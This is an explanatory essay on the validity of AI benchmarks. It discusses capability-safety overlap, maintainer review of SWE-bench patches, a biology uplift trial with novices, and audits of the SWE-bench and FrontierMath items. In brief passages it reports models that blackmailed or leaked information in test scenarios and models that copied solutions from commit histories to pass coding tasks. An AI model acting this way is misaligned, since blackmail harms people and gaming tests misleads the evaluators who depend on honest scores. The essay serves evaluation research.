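Existing benchmarks don't fit this design well, because nobody planned them as a set and few if any have enough validity evidence to serve as the standard for judging another. A low correlation between two reasoning benchmarks might mean that one is invalid, or that they are based on different but defensible definitions of reasoning.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a shared label, such as "reasoning" or "bias". They then correlated the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks and compared pairs that share a label with pairs that don't.

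Capability benchmarks with different labels often correlated as strongly as those with the same label. This is weak discriminant validity, because a "knowledge" ranking and a "reasoning" ranking may provide much the same information. Safety benchmarks correlated weakly even when they shared a label. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks with the same label, as in the example with the swapped weights.

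These results are hard to interpret because some of the labels are broad, reflecting vague descriptions of aims in the benchmark papers. Two benchmarks labelled "bias" may be intended to measure different things, so weak agreement between them is a reason to read both definitions and does not show that either benchmark is faulty.

The comparison is more useful when a single benchmark correlates more strongly with tests of something else than with tests of what it is meant to measure. BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, is an example. Desai and colleagues found that its average correlation, ignoring sign, was stronger with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues had found in 2023, with different models and a different method, that BBQ scores are associated with reasoning scores. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias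 result that companies report for new commercial models. A developer who reports only this score therefore has little evidence about bias.

### Capability or model size?

Capability benchmarks are probably hard to tell apart partly because models vary so much in size. The open models in Desai's sample range from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Similarly, reading and arithmetic scores would be highly correlated in a group of children aged six to sixteen, because older children do better on both.

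A strict standard of discriminant validity, under which tests of different capabilities must be uncorrelated, is unrealistic. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls for checks that reasoning scores are uncorrelated with theoretically distinct capabilities such as social intelligence. But if increasing model size improves both, even perfect tests of the two would correlate. Campbell and Fiske's standard is easier to apply because it only requires tests of different constructs to correlate less than tests of the same construct.

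Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate model size from capability using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts, so size explains some of the overlap but far from all of it.

The usual tool for finding capabilities behind many scores is a *factor model*. It treats the score of model $m$ on subtask $i$ as

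$$x_{mi}=\sum_k L_{ik}f_{mk}+e_{mi}$$

where $f_{mk}$ is the model's level of capability $k$, $L_{ik}$ is how much the subtask depends on that capability, and $e_{mi}$ is error specific to the subtask. The analyst supplies only the scores, and the software looks for the few factors that best account for the correlations. If size raises nearly every score, the software will tend to find one large factor that affects every subtask, and an analyst may mistake it for general intelligence.

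Kearns found a general factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the subtasks share. Ilić and Gignac found one in 2024 and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns argues that the factor simply reflects model size. The evidence for this is mixed, because size explained only 47% of the variation in Kearns's factor. The rest could reflect better training data or methods, which also improve performance on many tasks at once.

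Kearns's *structured capabilities model* adds size as a known cause of the capabilities:

$$f_{mk}=w_k\log n_m+u_{mk}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of parameters, $w_k$ is how much capability $k$ grows with size, and $u_{mk}$ is the part that size doesn't explain, so two models of the same size can differ in capability. Kearns also replaces each score $x$ with $\log\frac{x-c}{1-x}$, up to a constant and a scale factor, where $c$ is the score from random guessing. This allows for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow, staying near the guessing rate for small models and levelling off near 100% for large ones.

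In the structured model, no factor dominates. The three largest account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns associates them with simple counting and parsing, with sarcasm and common sense, and with keeping track of several steps. A version that used the transformed scores but left out size gave almost the same split, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the transformation, rather than the addition of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The version with size fit better on two measures that penalise complexity and worse on the measures that don't.

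Kearns also tested prediction by leaving out one subtask at a time. Each method estimated models' capabilities from the other 18 subtasks. It then learned how those capabilities relate to scores on the omitted subtask, using the lowest-scoring 80% of models, and predicted the top 20%'s scores on that subtask.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 |
| Principal components of the scores, which allow for no measurement error | 1.473 |
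| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |

Both methods that use other benchmark scores predicted much better than size alone. The structured model's advantage over principal components is less certain. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of that difference came from a single subtask about what time of day a person could have done something.

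All 19 subtasks are multiple-choice and come from one benchmark, so Kearns covers only the multiple-choice part of the table above and cannot separate an ability from skill with the format. The 4,395 models are also less independent than 4,395 people would be. Ilić and Gignac removed models they considered redundant from the same leaderboard and kept only 591 of 3,862. Kearns acknowledges the limits of using a single benchmark and says the method has not yet been tried on safety.

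### Do safety scores measure safety?

Overlap with capability matters especially for safety benchmarks, because a developer can present a higher score as progress on safety when the model has only become more capable. Ren and colleagues called this "safetywashing" in 2024, after finding that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score.

Some overlap is legitimate. A model that can't follow a long record of an agent's actions can't recognise that the agent did something dangerous, so a good test of that skill will favour capable models. What a buyer needs to know is whether the safety score adds information that the capability score doesn't already provide. A partial correlation estimates this:

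$$r_{so\cdot c}=\frac{r_{so}-r_{sc}\,r_{oc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{oc}^2)}}$$

where $s$ is the safety score, $o$ is a safety outcome and $c$ is capability. Suppose a safety score correlates 0.6 with how rarely models cause harm in use, which looks useful. If capability correlates 0.8 with the score and 0.7 with the outcome, the partial correlation is only 0.09. The buyer could have used the capability score instead.

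Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied a rank-based version of this method to agent safety benchmarks. They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with a combination of MMLU and GPQA. The overlap between a safety score and capability depended on what the safety score counted.

R-Judge asks a model whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. The average of models' accuracy on safe records and their accuracy on unsafe records correlated 0.71 with their MMLU scores. Their accuracy on safe records alone correlated only 0.16 with MMLU, even though both measures come from the same set of answers.

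R-Judge's headline metric, the F1 score, can also reward a model for calling every record unsafe. F1 combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" scores $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. In R-Judge, $\pi$ is 0.527, so such a model scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

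Low capability can also make a model look safe. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and the score doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused the tasks or been unable to do them. The same model labeled only 4% of R-Judge's safe records as safe.

After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores correlated 0.72 with how well models resisted harmful requests in a separate test that used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. AgentHarm scores therefore provide information that MMLU and GPQA scores don't. But both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence for that behaviour, not safety in general. The 95% interval for the correlation is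 also very wide, from 0.17 to 0.97.

More capable models don't always score better on safety tests. In fictional scenarios designed to elicit blackmail or information leaks, models with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Averaging this test with R-Judge, on which more capable models do better, would combine opposite trends in a single "safety" score.

The newer results make it hard to argue that safety benchmarks in general just measure capability. If capability raised scores on all the safety benchmarks in Desai's study, those scores should have correlated strongly with each other, but often they did not. The overlap with capability is a problem with particular benchmarks and scoring rules, and developers can check for it by reporting a benchmark's correlation with capability next to the safety score.

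Checking a test against other tests or real outcomes requires enough models. Across 18 models, Wang's team found almost no correlation (0.02) between the share of R-Judge's safe records that models correctly called safe and their safety scores on AgentHarm. With only seven models, the correlation had been −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognising harmless behaviour also carried out more of the harmful tasks. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. None of the safety scores predicted success at ordinary customer-service tasks once the team accounted for capability, but this is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because the study could reliably detect only correlations above about 0.62.

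### From scores to outcomes

Even tests with ideal correlations may all leave out the same thing that matters in practice. An evaluator can check for this by comparing scores with outcomes. *Predictive validity* is how well scores predict a later outcome, and *concurrent validity* is how well they match an outcome measured at about the same time. A law firm might compare models' bar exam marks with the results of cases a year later, or with lawyers' opinions of the models' drafts that week. Neither comparison would show whether the finding holds for a firm that practises a different kind of law, which is a question of *external validity*.

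SWE-bench Verified scores models' patches with automated tests, but in practice a project's maintainer decides whether to accept a patch. To compare the two, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's repositories to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted at the time. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

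The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their decisions are strict or inconsistent. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

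Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards, while others didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the code. Better prompts might solve many of the style problems. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore presents the gap as a warning against reading a benchmark score as the share of a model's patches that would be useful, and does not claim that models can't write acceptable patches.

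A benchmark can overstate usefulness and still rank models correctly, as it would if maintainers accepted half as many patches as the tests did for every model. Its scores would then be reliable for choosing between models, but not for estimating how much work a model will save. METR's study included only five models, too few to determine how well the rankings agree. It found some evidence that acceptance rates are rising more slowly than scores, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR kept only the models that were state of the art when released.

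Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that developers write these tests to check one specific change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a spot check of 31 failed patches covering 27 problems, it found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. The assumption therefore probably had little effect on the result.

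### A laboratory trial with novices

In the patch study, maintainers judged the same work that the tests had scored. Biology benchmarks are much further from the outcome that worries governments. They test whether a model can answer questions, but people use the results to judge whether it would help an untrained person carry out dangerous laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that inference with a randomised trial. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence representing the main steps in producing a virus: cell culture,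 molecular cloning and virus production. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used a model.

The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose them for their results on tests of laboratory protocols, virology and cloning. Research that the paper cites found that frontier models at the time outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting.

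The novices did not benefit nearly as much. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better in cell culture (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

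Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, this estimate implies that about 28% would succeed with a language model, but anything from 15% to 52% is plausible.

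Several things could explain why the test results differed from the trial results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Some of the work depends on physical skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model. Also, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image for analysis, so better training in how to use the models might have produced more benefit.

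Language models could still help novices despite these results. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The interval for a typical task also includes a doubling of the success rate, which would matter a great deal for biological weapons risk.

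The trial also can't show whether models with higher biology scores help more, because participants could switch freely between models and no outcome can be matched to a single model's score. The trial does test the broad inference that models that give expert-level answers will greatly benefit novices. Experts and experienced forecasters had made a similar inference, predicting that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them.

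Its external validity is also limited. Most participants were undergraduates with four hours of training in using language models. They did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they completed the steps separately rather than as one continuous project. The models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Such a trial takes months, so developers have usually released stronger models by the time the results appear.

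### Classroom ratings and pupils' learning

A model's ratings can also agree with experts' ratings without tracking the outcome that the experts' judgement is meant to improve. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons for nine- to eleven-year-olds in the United States. The models rated seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Hardy and Kim compared these ratings with those of trained observers and with *value-added measures*, which estimate how much more each teacher's pupils learned that year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

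They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of lessons. Leaving ties aside,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the model and the outcome put in the same order, and $D$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation, and a negative value means that the model tends to prefer lessons by teachers whose pupils learned less.

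The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the observers' ratings. Models that were closer to the observers did not agree correspondingly better with pupils' learning, and their agreement with learning was often negative. Hardy and Kim also combined the models' ratings, giving more weight to models that scored higher on benchmarks of teaching knowledge. This often made agreement with learning worse, which is direct evidence against using those benchmarks to choose a model for this task.

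Changing the model or prompt would not reliably fix the problem. Hardy and Kim used generalizability theory to break down the variation in the squared difference between ratings and learning, and attributed only 15% of it to the choice of model and prompt. Much of the rest depended on the particular lesson. For example, 19% came from combinations of model, lesson and aspect of teaching, so a model that did well on one lesson could do badly on another.

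Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share a bias because they were trained on similar internet text, which contains almost no real classroom conversation. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the training data, so the cause remains uncertain. The comparison with the observers is also uneven. The observers watched videos, while the models received only part of a transcript, which doesn't convey a teacher's tone of voice or show whether students have stopped listening.

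### When the outcome measure is imperfect

These outcomes may be poor measures too, so a benchmark that does not match them is not necessarily invalid. Maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. Value-added measures are noisy estimates of a teacher's effect, and so few people completed three laboratory tasks that one or two people could change the comparison.

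This objection is strong when the evaluator has found only a weak correlation and the error is random, because random error weakens correlations. The evaluator should then estimate the error and allow for it, as METR did with the human patches. The evaluator can also compare the benchmark with the best available predictor. Hardy and Kim included teachers' experience and earlier value-added scores as baselines, since no rating could predict such a noisy outcome perfectly.

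The right correction depends on the kind of error. Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accept a share $a$ of good patches and a share $b$ of bad ones, and accept a share $A$ overall, the share of good patches is

$$g=\frac{A-b}{a-b}$$

With $A=0.34$, $a=0.68$ and $b=0$, the result is 50%. If maintainers also accept 10% of bad patches ($b=0.1$), it falls to 41%. Accepting bad patches would therefore make METR's adjusted rates too favourable to the models, and the real gap would be larger than 24 points.

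Random error pulls a correlation towards zero, but it doesn't make a positive relation negative, except by chance in a small sample. If a model's ratings are consistently negatively related to learning, the ratings or the measure of learning must have some systematic fault.

Systematic faults are harder to correct. If value-added measures partly reflect which pupils a school assigns to which teacher, more data won't remove the bias. An evaluator can try a second outcome with different weaknesses. When METR repeated its analysis, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, the gap hardly changed. The choice of outcome mattered more in the laboratory trial, where the completion rates suggest no benefit from language models but the record of individual steps suggests a modest one.

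How much an outcome's flaws matter also depends on what people want to know. If a developer just wants a project to accept a patch, the maintainer's decision is the outcome that matters, even if it is inconsistent. But a company that wants code it can maintain cheaply for years can use that decision only as a proxy, and would need evidence that accepted patches cause fewer problems later.

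## Why validating an existing benchmark is expensive

Checking a benchmark's items is one of the easier ways to collect validity evidence. Yet 2026 audits of three prominent benchmarks found serious faults in at least 16%, about 30% and 42% of their items, even though experts had reviewed two of the three before release.

### Two audits of coding benchmarks

SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem but not the tests its patch must pass. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an early check in which 93 Python developers examined 1,699 of these tasks. Three developers separately rated each task on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any of the three saw a serious fault. This removed 68.3%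 of the tasks, and OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

Many of those 500 still had the faults that the developers had been looking for. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't specify. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails unless it defines a function with that name. In 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

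The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. o3 consistently solved those, so their tests are unlikely to be too strict, but some may be too lenient, and an audit of failures can't detect that. Because of the faults, a model with no inside knowledge of the projects would struggle to exceed about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

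OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before reading the filter's analysis. In parallel, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement.

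The engineers judged 249 tasks broken (34.1% of the benchmark), and the researcher working with the agents judged 200 broken (27.4%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The engineers named lenient tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the researcher. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

### Errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original, very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, October 2025) puts the original error rate at 7% and reports that Epoch AI knew of uncorrected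 errors in only 2% of problems.

Both estimates were far too low. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that a thorough human review would follow. The corrected version came out a month later. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Epoch AI's announcements don't include how many people checked each problem.

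If the error rate was already near 42% in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight, though this figure is rough because the set has grown since then. A reviewer who follows the author's solution instead of solving the problem independently can easily repeat the author's mistake.

The missed errors undermined one of Epoch AI's conclusions. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that existing models could solve at most about 70% of the problems in the three lower tiers, even with repeated attempts. It allowed 10% for errors and concluded that the models probably couldn't solve the remaining 20%. The corrections and removals in 2026 affected 43% of the problems in those tiers. Allowing 43% for errors instead of 10% leaves no remainder, so the calculation no longer supports the conclusion that the models couldn't solve some of the sound problems.

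### What an item audit costs

OpenAI attributes its findings on SWE-bench Verified to "multiple extensive human labeling campaigns", but neither OpenAI nor Epoch reports the hours or the cost. A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

$$C = n \times r \times h \times w$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $r$ is the number of reviewers per item, $h$ is the hours each review takes and $w$ is the hourly rate. If three reviewers spend half an hour on each of 500 items at $100 an hour, the audit costs $75,000. The table applies the same half hour and hourly rate to OpenAI's three reviews.

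| Review | Items | Reviewers per item | Total reviews | Illustrative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 | 3 | 5,097 | $254,850 |
| SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | 138 | 6 | 828 | $41,400 |
| SWE-bench Pro, July 2026 | 286 | 5 | 1,430 | $71,500 |

The 2024 review is the most expensive because OpenAI also had to review the tasks it rejected. It collected about ten reviews for every task in the final benchmark.

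Half an hour is too short for the hardest items. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and some take days. If two mathematicians each spent four hours on each of the 350 problems, the review would cost $280,000 at the same rate of $100 an hour. The formula also leaves out the cost of training reviewers, settling disagreements, correcting items and running the models again.

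Using fewer reviewers saves money but misses more faults. Suppose each reviewer misses 40% of faults, independently of the others. Three reviewers would together miss 6.4%, and six would miss 0.4%. In practice, reviewers tend to overlook the same subtle faults, so adding reviewers helps less than this.

Adding reviewers also removes more sound items if one objection is enough to remove an item. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of sound items, three reviewers remove 27% of them and six remove 47%. Removing items can also narrow what the benchmark covers. About 22% of tasks in the original SWE-bench would take an experienced engineer an hour or more, compared with under 10% in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI kept as many of the longest tasks as it could.

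An audit like this only shows whether the items are sound. It provides no evidence that they cover software engineering well, that models solve them without remembering the fixes, or that scores predict anything outside the test. It also applies to only one version of the benchmark. When Epoch AI corrected the wording of one problem in January 2026, it reran every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

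### Why the costs recur

A one-time expense of $75,000 is small for a large AI company. The argument that validation is inherently expensive therefore depends on the expense recurring, and on other evidence of validity being slower and harder to get than an item audit.

Validity evidence supports a particular use of scores, so each new use needs some evidence of its own. In 2024, for example, OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether a model had reached a "Medium" level of risk from autonomy. Tests that reject valid solutions are dangerous for that use because they make a model look less capable than it is. For a company that wants to buy a coding assistant, tests that accept bad patches are a bigger problem. The harness can also differ between uses, and GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness.

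Evidence that a benchmark's items are sound carries over to a new use, but other validity evidence has to be gathered again. In *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) advises evaluators who reuse a benchmark to document how it relates to their purpose and whether its difficulty suits that purpose, and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. The network acknowledges that third-party evaluators will often be short of resources.

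Outcome studies, such as the laboratory trial with novices, take longer than any of these checks, and developers may release stronger models before the results appear.

Extra money doesn't quickly produce more people who can check hard items. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop FrontierMath, and their expertise is not interchangeable. Fields medalist Timothy Gowers said the problems he looked at were outside his area and he had no idea how to solve them. Grading written proofs takes experts even more work. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a project that paid graders to spend two days at Harvard judging AI-written proofs, which one person involved called "a painful, thankless task".

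Mathematicians can avoid some of this work by using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. An expert still has to confirm that the problem means the same in Lean as in English. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that AI translated 18 of the benchmark's 68 problems into Lean, and warns that errors may remain because Epoch AI's staff are not Lean experts.

Auditors can save effort by starting with suspicious items, but they need item-level data to find them. OpenAI knew which tasks o3 had failed, so it could review 138 tasks instead of 500. With six reviewers per task, that meant 828 reviews instead of 3,000. An outsider who has only a published total would have to review all 500 tasks or first run the model 64 times on each, which is 32,000 attempts. Developers could save outsiders this work by releasing their item-level results.

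Some benchmarks also keep their items private to prevent contamination. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had exclusive access to most of the private problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. This makes memorisation less likely, at least for models from other companies, but it prevents independent mathematicians from finding the errors.

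New models can also pass in new ways, which an old audit may not cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning drew on release notes that revealed a parameter the tests required but the task description left out. An audit of only the tasks that GPT-5.2 failed would have missed faults like this.

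A new tool can change what a score measures even when the model follows the rules. In Epoch's October 2025 analysis, ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search, and it solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system had solved. Epoch permits search, but a score obtained with it partly reflects skill at finding obscure results.

### Benchmarks that last about a year

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute saturation to better models and the likely presence of test data in training, and note that it creates a continuous need for new benchmarks. The host of Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* says that most benchmarks saturate within months and very good ones within a year or two.

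Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was nearly saturated in about 14 months. Its first version dates from 1 July 2025, and some of its problems can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro set an early record of 13%, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra.

The corrected version had an even shorter useful life. When Epoch AI released it in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 88% on Tier 4 (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so the tier had little room left to distinguish stronger models.

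Short lifetimes raise the cost of validation for each month of use. If a benchmark lasts $L$ months and validation takes the first $d$ of them, a validation that costs $C$ works out at

$$\frac{C}{L-d}$$

for each month in which people can use the validated scores. With a cost of $75,000 and a six-month delay, that is about $9,400 a month for a benchmark that lasts 14 months, and about $660 a month for one that lasts ten years.

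Replacements for existing benchmarks are likely to cost more. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that reasoning benchmarks with text-only tasks that experts can do in hours and computers can easily grade are obsolete. It recommends alternatives such as longer tasks and work that people have to judge, and accepts that these take more time and money to create. If people have to judge the answers, evaluators also have to check the judges.

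Tom Adamczewski, who builds benchmarks at Epoch, replies in the podcast that the benefits may grow as fast as the costs, because knowing what models can do matters more as they become more powerful. That is a good reason to pay for benchmarks, but larger benefits don't make validation faster or help a small evaluator whose budget isn't growing.

### Uses that need little evidence

Not every use of a benchmark justifies this expense. A developer quickly comparing two versions of its own model can tolerate some broken items, because an item that neither version can pass doesn't affect the comparison. Even a saturated benchmark can show that models are able to do a certain kind of task.

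FrontierMath supports this objection. Epoch AI found that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the rankings similar. The errors therefore did little harm to people who had used the old version only to rank models, but they badly misled anyone who had used it to judge which problems models couldn't solve.

However, Epoch had to correct the benchmark to learn that the rankings would hold, and other faults do affect rankings. For example, OpenAI found evidence that models that had seen SWE-bench problems in training were more likely to solve them, because they knew details that the descriptions left out. The objection is therefore strongest when a wrong choice is easy to reverse, such as the choice of which of two models to try first. It means that fewer uses need expensive evidence, but supporting a decision about safety still costs as much.

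### Cost or incentives?

A different objection is that people neglect validation because nobody rewards them for it. A benchmark's creators would pay for an audit that mostly benefits other people. Eriksson and colleagues also cite research linking poor documentation to the low status of dataset work in machine learning, where building models earns more credit.

Some of the missing evidence would cost almost nothing to produce. Few of the papers in the review of 445 benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, although a standard error takes minutes to calculate. Expense doesn't seem to be the obstacle for large companies either. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on an ARC-AGI benchmark. The same amount would pay for several $75,000 audits.

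Maintainers may ignore even a free audit. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person reports auditing the entire benchmark and finding that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable. They told the maintainers and got no reply. This is one unverified account, but OpenAI's later audit found similar faults.

Incentives also affect which faults people look for. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, and examined tasks its own model had failed. A developer benefits from finding unfairly strict tests, because correcting them raises its scores. It has less reason to look for tests that are too lenient, although the filter for SWE-bench Pro checked for both.

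But poor incentives can't explain why motivated, well-funded organisations missed so many faults. OpenAI paid for three reviews per task in 2024 and discarded every task that drew a serious objection. Epoch recruited specialists, had them check each other's problems and offered rewards for finding errors. Both still released benchmarks with many faults, because the items were hard to check and the reviewers had limited time.

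Incentives therefore best explain the absence of evidence that takes little work to produce, such as error bars and replies to bug reports. The amount of work required better explains the lack of outcome studies and the faults that survived expert review. The two are connected because a creator with little to gain from an audit might still run one that takes an afternoon, but not one that takes six engineers several weeks.

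## Automated checks of benchmark items

Experts who have time to review only 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items need a way to choose them. Some researchers choose the items from patterns in models' answers, and others have an AI agent inspect every item first. A third approach uses language models to judge whether a benchmark suits a particular use and population. People still need to check the results of all three.

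### Screening items by models' answers

One GSM8K question is about a car bought for \$20,000 in 2007, whose price falls "at a constant rate of 21% per year". The answer key subtracts 21% of the original price each year, which gives \$7,400 in 2010. A model that subtracts 21% of the remaining value each year gets about \$9,861 and is marked wrong. If strong models tend to use the second method, they will do worse on this question than weak models, and an evaluator can spot this reversal from the scores without reading the question.

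Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, search for such reversals. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its mean score, and assume that this score captures everything the answers reveal about the model's ability. Two models with the same score then count as equally able, whichever items they got right. The assumption implies the item response model with one ability and equal discrimination for every item, known as the Rasch model. Under it, an AI model's chance $p_i$ of answering item $i$ correctly always rises with its ability. If $X_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers to different items are otherwise independent, then across models

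$$\operatorname{Cov}(X_i,X_k)=\operatorname{Cov}(p_i,p_k)\ge 0$$

because two quantities that both rise with ability can't move in opposite directions. From this, the team derives three statistics that should not be negative for a sound item:

- **Average tetrachoric correlation** with the other items. A tetrachoric correlation treats each right-or-wrong answer as a cut-off on a continuous scale and estimates how strongly the two scales correlate.
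- **Item scalability**, which adds up the item's covariances with all the other items and compares the sum with what chance would produce.
- **Item-total correlation**, the correlation between models' results on the item and their total scores.

The team took the answers of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks from HELM, a public leaderboard. For each benchmark, they ranked the items by average tetrachoric correlation and had reviewers check the 50 most anomalous. The reviewers included two licensed medical professionals for the medical benchmarks and a native speaker for a Thai one. They looked for ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and correct answers that the scoring script rejected. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) were faulty. Once the models' answers have been collected, the calculation takes about a minute for 1,000 items.

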